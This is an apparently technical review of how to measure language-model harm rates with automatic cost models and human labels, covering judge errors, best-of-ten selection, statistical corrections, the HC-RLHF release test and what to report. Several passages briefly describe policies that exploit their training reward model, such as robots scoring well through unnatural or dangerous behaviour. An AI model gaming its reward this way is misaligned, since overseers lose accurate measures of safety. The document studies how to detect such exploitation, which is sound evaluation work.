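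In one of those two settings, 94 percent of the Answer-Only policy's stories at its peak rating began with the same line. A policy can thus get a high rating even when its stories are alike in a way that a person reading a few dozen of them would notice immediately.

### Errors on the highest-scoring behaviour

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a similar weakness in simulated robot control. A language model, Claude Opus 5, wrote reward functions for training the robots. In some of the methods tested, it also rated how well the trained robot completed the task, using frames of its behaviour, and these ratings determined which reward function to keep.

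Two of the paper's researchers rated 257 clips of the robots. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings differed from the benchmark's own score by about 0.23 on average, whether that score was low, intermediate or high. The automatic judge did about as well as the researchers on low-scoring clips and slightly better on intermediate ones. On high-scoring clips, its average difference from the benchmark almost doubled, to about 0.42, so a judge like this becomes less useful as the policies improve. If the researchers and the judge rated the same clips, their ratings of the high-scoring ones must have differed by at least 0.19 on average.

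The benchmark is also an imperfect standard. In tasks that required a humanoid robot to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted robot could earn a comparable reward by hopping while facing backwards. Some failures weren't visible on video. One policy for scratching a patient's arm scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

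These findings come from a small study in a different field, and the raters knew the study's purpose. The findings still give developers a reason to check a language model's best-scoring replies separately.

### Choosing the best of ten replies

Pandit and colleagues tested how well scores work for selecting replies, using 80 prompts. The Safe RLHF and CS-RLHF policies each generated ten replies to every prompt, and the researchers chose one using a formula that combined reward with a penalty for high cost. A human expert then judged the chosen replies.

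| Expert's verdict on the 80 chosen replies | Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 49 (61%) | 76 (95%) |
| Helpful | 76 (95%) | 73 (91%) |
| Safe and helpful | 44 (55%) | 73 (91%) |

The difference in safety is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that selecting replies with one cost model works better than with the other. The policies differ, and the test description doesn't specify which cost model was used to select the replies in each arm.

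The policies alone could account for nearly all of the gap. In a separate test with one reply per prompt, people judged 64.0 percent of the Safe RLHF policy's replies safe and 93.6 percent of the CS-RLHF policy's. Choosing the best of ten replies may therefore have added little, although the two tests used different samples of prompts from the same collection.

A better experiment would use each cost model to choose from each policy's replies, and compare those choices with random ones. It would also need human labels for all ten replies to each prompt. An unsafe choice was avoidable if at least one of the ten replies was safe, so these labels would show how many of the 31 unsafe choices in the Safe RLHF arm were avoidable.

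Pandit and colleagues also offer a guarantee for this kind of selection. If at least one reply has a cost below the threshold and the penalty is large enough, the chosen reply's cost will exceed the threshold by at most a small amount. The guarantee applies to the cost model's score rather than a human verdict, so a harmful reply that the model scores as safe still satisfies it. They also warn that generating more replies may not help when the models make errors. As a more robust alternative, they propose choosing a reply at random, with better-scoring replies more likely to be chosen.

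### Keeping the training model and the evaluator apart

A developer should train the policy with one model and evaluate it with another. The two models should learn from different prompts, replies and labels, preferably with labels from different annotators, since models trained on the same labels can learn the same human mistakes. The unified models in Safe RLHF were only partly separate from the models used for training.

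If possible, the evaluator should also start from a different base model, because models with a common origin may share blind spots. But Malik and colleagues found that training can suffer when the reward model and the policy come from different families. A developer can therefore use the policy's family for the reward model used in training and another family for the evaluator.

An evaluator loses some of its independence whenever a developer uses it to make choices. Suppose a training run produces 47 equally good checkpoints, and the evaluator's rating of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 30 Elo points. The highest-rated checkpoint would appear about 67 points better than it is. Choosing training settings or prompts by the evaluator's score has a similar effect. The final comparison should use new prompts and either human labels or an evaluator that played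 no part in those choices.

### Checking each new policy

Whenever a developer adds a policy to the comparison, people should label a fresh random sample of its replies without seeing the scores or the policy's name. The developer can then calculate sensitivity and specificity for each policy separately.

If a cost model wrongly flags 5 percent of 300 safe replies from one policy and 10 percent of 300 from another, the false-alarm rates differ by 5 points, with a margin of error of about 4. Sensitivity is harder to compare. If a policy's harm rate is 5 percent, 300 random replies will include only about 15 unsafe ones. If the cost model catches 12 of them, the 95 percent interval for its sensitivity runs from 55 to 93 percent. A comparison this imprecise can't show that the error rates are equal.

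The developer should therefore label extra replies where mistakes matter most, which are the lowest-cost replies for a policy trained against a cost model and the highest-reward replies for one trained against a reward model. Training made these replies more common, and nobody would review them if people read only what the evaluator flags.

Suppose only 1 percent of the lowest-cost replies in the held-out set were unsafe, but people find 6 unsafe replies among 100 equally low-cost replies from the new policy. If the true rate were 1 percent, 6 or more would be unsafe in only about one in 2,000 such samples. The developer should then stop relying on the old error rates, even if the policy's average cost has fallen.

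Scoring checkpoints throughout training with both models also helps. If the training model's score keeps rising while the separate evaluator's score levels off or falls, the policy may be exploiting the training model, and the developer should have people label replies from before and after the scores diverge.

### When a second automatic evaluator helps

Two cost models can catch more harm than one, but only if they miss different replies. Suppose each misses a share m of unsafe replies, and φ is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

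m² + φ × m(1 − m)

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both if each misses 10% |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 (the same replies) | 10.0% |

Flagging a reply when either model flags it also produces more false alarms. If each model flags 5 percent of safe replies and these errors are independent, the pair flags almost 10 percent.

Two evaluators may rank the policies in the same order because they share an error. If both give higher scores to replies that sound cautious, their agreement adds little evidence that the higher-scoring policy is safer. Using evaluators with different developers or architectures makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out, because models from different companies may have been trained on the same public data.

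Developers can measure how often two cost models miss the same replies among those that people have labelled unsafe. If each model misses 10 of 100 such replies and their errors are independent, both would miss about one of the same replies. If they both miss the same seven, the correlation between their errors is (0.07 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.67, and the second model adds little protection.

This measurement should use replies from the new policy. Two models may make different mistakes on ordinary replies but share a weakness that the policy learned to exploit during training. Where the models disagree, at least one is wrong, so those replies are worth human review. A sample of the replies that both models pass also needs human labels, because reviewing only the disagreements would miss any harm that neither model detected.

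## Correcting the scores with human labels and reporting the result

Human labels on a new policy's replies can also correct the harm rate estimated with a cost model. The uncorrected rate can be far off. With the error rates from the test on 1,000 labelled replies, the CS-RLHF cost model would flag 5.7 percent of the replies from a policy with a harm rate of 1 percent, because false alarms would far outnumber the unsafe replies it caught. One of the two main corrections uses error rates that the developer measured earlier, possibly on other policies. The other uses a labelled random sample of the new policy's own replies.

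### Inverting the error rates

The first correction comes from medicine. Rogan and Gladen showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and they gave the necessary adjustment. For a cost model, it means solving the formula for the flagged share, f = (1 − Sp) + J × h, for the harm rate h:

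h = (f + Sp − 1) / J

If the CS-RLHF cost model, with 98.5 percent sensitivity and 95.3 percent specificity, flags 14.1 percent of a policy's replies, the corrected estimate of the unsafe share is (0.141 + 0.953 − 1) / 0.938, or about 10 percent.

Dividing by J also magnifies sampling error. The Safe RLHF cost model had a J of 0.094 in the same test, so the division multiplies any chance error in its flagged share by about 10.6. The correction becomes unstable when J is small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026), and high accuracy doesn't guarantee a large J (*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, 2026).

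The error rates are estimates too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance that includes their uncertainty. With N scored replies, and error rates measured on m₁ unsafe and m₀ safe replies, it is

Var(h) = [ f(1 − f)/N + h² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − h)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ] / J²

The table applies this to a policy with a harm rate of 10 percent and 5,000 scored replies, using error rates from the 534 unsafe and 466 safe replies in the earlier test.

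| Standard error of the harm rate | CS-RLHF cost model | Safe RLHF cost model |
|---|---|---|
| If the error rates were known exactly | 0.5 points | 4.2 points |
| With error rates estimated from 1,000 labels | 1.1 points | 13.6 points |

An estimate of 10 percent with a standard error of 13.6 points is useless. Even the CS-RLHF figure is disappointing, because labelling 1,000 of the policy's own replies, without using the cost model, would give a standard error of 0.95 points.

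One reason is that over half of those 1,000 labels went to unsafe replies. When most of a policy's replies are safe, the uncertainty comes mainly from the specificity estimate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 5.3 percent of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4 percent, but with a standard error of 3.7 points, mostly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 women without HIV. For the CS-RLHF example, an allocation rule from Lee and colleagues gives a ratio of about 11 labelled safe replies to every unsafe one. Dividing the 1,000 labels that way would lower the standard error from 1.1 to 0.9 points.

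Lee and colleagues also derived a condition for when this correction works better than using the same number of labels directly. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the labels come from a random sample of the policy's replies, and the number of scored replies is unlimited, both rates must be at least 93 percent when the harm rate is 10 percent, and at least 98 percent when it is 2 percent. None of the seven language-model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

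The method's main attraction is that a developer may be able to reuse earlier labels for many policies at no extra cost. But reuse is valid only if the error rates stay the same. If the CS-RLHF cost model's false-alarm rate rises from 4.7 to 9.7 percent on a new policy with a harm rate of 5 percent, correcting with the old error rates gives an estimate of 10 percent, twice the true rate. When J is 0.094, a one-point error in specificity shifts the estimate by roughly 9 points.

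The correction sometimes produces an impossible harm rate. If the CS-RLHF model flagged 3 percent of replies, for example, the corrected rate would be −1.8 percent. Edwards and colleagues explain that such a result can mean the assumed error rates don't apply to the new sample. It can also happen by chance when there are few replies. Reporting the rate as zero would hide the possible problem with the error rates.

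### Prediction-powered inference

The second correction needs no error rates from elsewhere. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the average prediction on a large unlabelled sample and adjust it by the average error on a small labelled one. Let v be 1 if the cost model flags a reply and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if people label it unsafe and 0 otherwise. With N unlabelled and n labelled replies from the same policy,

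h = (average of v over the N replies) + (average of y − v over the n replies)

Var(h) = Var(y − v)/n + Var(v)/N

Take a policy with a harm rate of 10 percent, 5,000 scored replies, 300 labelled ones and the CS-RLHF cost model. False alarms make up about 4.2 percent of all replies and misses about 0.15 percent, so y − v has a variance of 0.0423. The flagged share of 14.1 percent gives v a variance of 0.1211. The standard error is

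√( 0.0423/300 + 0.1211/5000 ) = 0.0129

or about 1.3 points. The 300 labels alone would give √(0.09/300), about 1.7 points, and it would take about 545 labels to match the combined estimate.

Error rates don't have to carry over between policies, because the labelled sample measures the cost model's average error on the policy being scored. On the policy with a false-alarm rate of 9.7 percent, the model flags 14.1 percent of the replies, and the labelled sample would on average show that this is 9.1 points too high. Subtracting the excess gives the correct harm rate of 5 percent.

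Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the labelled set has a different harm rate from the policy, even when the judge's error rates are the same on both. In the 1,000-reply test set, people labelled 53.4 percent of replies unsafe and the CS-RLHF model flagged 54.8 percent, an excess of 1.4 points. Subtracting that excess from the flagged share of 14.1 percent would give 12.7 percent, while the Rogan-Gladen formula would give the correct 10 percent. An old, balanced test set can therefore be used for the Rogan-Gladen correction, provided the judge's error rates still hold, but prediction-powered inference needs fresh labels from each policy.

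Neither method corrects the human labels themselves. If annotators apply a strict rule, both estimate the harm rate under that rule.

### When the correction is worse than the labels alone

A poor cost model can make the basic method less precise than ignoring the model, as *PPI++* (2023) points out. That paper's refinement adds a weight λ. Following the form given in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the estimate is

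h = (harm rate in the labelled sample) + λ × (flagged share of the unlabelled replies − flagged share of the labelled replies)

If the labelled sample contains an unusually large share of flagged replies, it probably also contains too many unsafe ones, so the formula lowers the estimate. Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 uses only the labels. The best value is Cov(y, v) / [ Var(v) × (1 + n/N) ], which the developer estimates from the data. The table shows calculated standard errors for 300 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled replies.

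| Policy and cost model | Labels alone | Basic method | With the best λ | Labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate 10%, CS-RLHF | 1.7 points | 1.3 points | 1.1 points | about 780 |
| Harm rate 2%, CS-RLHF | 0.8 points | 1.3 points | 0.7 points | about 410 |
| Harm rate 10%, Safe RLHF | 1.7 points | 2.3 points | 1.7 points | about 303 |

Using the Safe RLHF cost model helps about as much as collecting three extra human labels. The CS-RLHF model helps far more, but its benefit is smaller on the safer policy, where its false alarms greatly outnumber the unsafe replies.

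The last column follows from a formula for effective sample size in Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*:

n_eff = n / [ 1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N_total) ]

where N_total counts all the replies, labelled and unlabelled, and ρ is the correlation between the model's verdicts and the human labels. For safe-or-unsafe verdicts, ρ² = J² × h(1 − h) / [ f(1 − f) ]. With the CS-RLHF error rates, it is 0.65 at a harm rate of 10 percent, 0.28 at 2 percent and 0.16 at 1 percent. The same cost model therefore saves less labelling as the policies it scores become safer.

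Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. For safety verdicts, this limit applies to any cost model that makes errors at least as often as the policy gives unsafe replies. The CS-RLHF cost model errs on nearly 5 percent of replies when most are safe, so it can't cut the labelling by more than half for a policy with a harm rate of 2 percent. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the savings were even smaller than the limit allows.

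Using a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict can further reduce the number of human labels needed, because prediction-powered inference accepts any number as a prediction. A reply that barely crosses the threshold then counts for less than one far above it. The developer should fit the probability curve to labels that aren't used for the correction. Arawjo warns that adjusting a judge on the labels used for the correction makes its error look smaller than it is, even if the developer only rewords the prompt after reading a few disagreements.

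### Sampling the replies to label

Prediction-powered inference makes no assumption about the cost model's accuracy, but it depends on how the developer chose the labelled replies. If people label flagged replies at a higher rate than passed ones, flagged replies might make up 28 percent of the labelled sample instead of 14 percent. False alarms are then over-represented, the average excess appears to be 8.4 points instead of 4.1, and the basic method estimates a harm rate of 5.7 percent instead of 10. That estimate looks plausible, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. If people labelled only flagged replies, the estimate would be −16 percent.

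Unequal sampling is acceptable if the developer sets each reply's chance of selection in advance, keeps every chance above zero, and divides each labelled difference by that chance. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that unequal sampling makes a study more efficient when it assigns more human ratings to the kinds of items whose ratings the judge predicts poorly. For a cost model, those might be replies near the threshold or replies that open with a refusal.

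Developers may also want to stop labelling once the answer is clear. Ordinary intervals don't allow this, because repeated checking makes a significant result more likely to appear by chance. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers intervals that stay valid whenever labelling stops. They remained valid in tests where all the judges were biased in the same direction, and where all of them failed together on about 8 percent of items. The intervals were valid because items were chosen randomly for human review, and the judges' quality affected only how many labels the method needed.

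### The safety test in HC-RLHF

HC-RLHF, a 2025 variant of Safe RLHF, includes a formal test for deciding whether to release a policy. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set aside 4,000 data points for it. They train a candidate policy on the rest of the data under a deliberately pessimistic cost limit, and then score its replies to the held-out prompts with the cost model. From the average cost, the standard deviation s and the number of replies m, they calculate an upper confidence bound:

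U = average cost + t × s/√m

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for an error level of 10 percent and a large sample. The procedure returns the policy if U is zero or less, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. Suppose 4,000 costs have a standard deviation of 5. With an average of −0.20, U is −0.10 and the policy passes. With an average of −0.05, U is +0.05 and it fails.

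The procedure is guaranteed to return a policy with an expected cost above zero at most 10 percent of the time. Chittepu and colleagues checked this in 30 trials with a small Qwen model and saw no failures, which puts the failure rate below about 10 percent with 95 percent confidence. But they used the same cost model to identify failures, so the trials tested the statistics and not whether the cost model agrees with people.

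That agreement is a particular concern because the cost model was trained only on harmfulness comparisons, which don't set a zero point. If every cost were 1 lower, the policy that failed above would pass with a U of −0.95. The test also limits average cost, so very low costs on safe replies can offset high costs on unsafe ones. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee depends on users sending the same mix of prompts as the test set.

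The HC-RLHF paper compares the policies using an outside judge, GPT-4o-mini. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated the HC-RLHF policy's reply less harmful 46 times and the Safe RLHF policy's 29 times for one base model. For another base model, the counts were 49 and 33. Neither difference is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and the paper reports no human safety labels for these policies.

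The procedure could test for harm if people labeled a random sample of the candidate's replies to the held-out prompts. The developer would then calculate an upper bound on the harm rate instead of the average cost. With 300 labels, each for a different prompt, the developer could conclude at the same 10 percent error level that the harm rate is below 5 percent if 9 or fewer replies were unsafe. A policy with a true harm rate of 2 percent would pass about 92 percent of the time. Prediction-powered inference could tighten this bound if the cost model is good, and the bound would remain valid even if it isn't, as long as the sample was random and large enough.

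### Choosing between the cost model, a correction and human labels

A developer can use the cost model alone for decisions that people will check later, such as which of 40 checkpoints to label or when to inspect a training run. A published harm rate, or a claim that one policy is safer than another, needs human labels even if the model agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations, using a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to compare equally good systems still gave false positives about 37 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for a sound test.

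If the developer can label a random sample from each policy, prediction-powered inference with a fitted λ is usually the best choice. To compare two policies on the same prompts, people should label both replies to each sampled prompt, and the developer should correct the difference directly. The Rogan-Gladen correction is a stopgap for a policy without labels. Its result is easier to judge if the developer repeats the calculation for a range of plausible error rates, as Edwards and colleagues suggest.

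Human labels alone are better when the cost model adds little precision, or when there are few enough replies for people to read them all. They are also the simplest choice for very safe policies, although a few hundred labels may then include hardly any unsafe replies, which makes all the usual confidence intervals rough.

Cost models seem to have no accepted pass mark. The closest is Arawjo's rule of thumb, derived from simulations of language-model judges, that ρ² should be at least 0.4 and that a judge below 0.2 isn't worth using. For safe-or-unsafe verdicts, these values correspond to kappas of roughly 0.6 and 0.4. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each system compared, and his software won't calculate a correction with fewer than 15. Thirty labels would be far too few to measure a harm rate of a few percent.

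This rule concerns how much labelling a judge saves, not whether its uncorrected scores are safe to use. A cost model that passes at one harm rate can also fail at another. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the CS-RLHF model's kappa would fall from 0.94 on the balanced test set to 0.28 on a policy with a harm rate of 1 percent, where its ρ² of 0.16 would be below even the lower threshold.

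### What to report

Readers can judge a model-based harm rate only if they know how the developer produced it. A report should state

- the cost model's exact checkpoint and template, and whether the model or its training data helped to train any of the policies
- the threshold, and which labels the developer used to choose it
- the source of the prompts, and the number of scored and labelled replies from each policy
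- who labelled the replies, under what rule, how often they agreed, and how the developer drew the sample
- sensitivity and specificity for each policy, with intervals
- the raw flagged share, the corrected harm rate and its interval, and the correction method
- the estimate from the human labels alone

Arawjo's checklist for language-model judges covers much of this and adds ρ² and the effective sample size. The human-only estimate is important because it doesn't depend on the cost model, so a large gap between it and the corrected figure would suggest a mistake in the sampling or the calculation.

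An invented example shows how short such a report can be. The cost model is the final checkpoint of an in-house model, run with the template from its model card. It shares no training data with either policy. The threshold is a cost of 1.2, chosen on separate labels. Each policy gave one reply to each of 5,300 prompts from user traffic. Three people labelled a random 300 replies from each policy under a written rule, without knowing which policy wrote each reply, and the majority label was used. Any two of them agreed on 94 percent of replies. The corrected rates use prediction-powered inference with a fitted λ, and the brackets contain 95 percent intervals.

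| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of 5,000 unlabelled replies | 14.4% | 14.2% |
| Unsafe replies flagged (sensitivity) | 32 of 33, 97% (85–99) | 14 of 15, 93% (70–99) |
| Safe replies passed (specificity) | 254 of 267, 95% (92–97) | 258 of 285, 91% (87–93) |
| Harm rate from human labels alone | 11.0% (7.9–15.0) | 5.0% (3.1–8.1) |
| Corrected harm rate | 10.6% (8.4–12.8) | 5.2% (3.1–7.3) |
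| ρ² | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Effective number of labels | about 780 | about 410 |

The cost model flagged almost equal shares of the two policies' replies, but the corrected harm rates differ by 5.4 points. If we treat the two samples as independent, the 95 percent interval for that difference is 2.4 to 8.5 points, so policy B is safer on these prompts.
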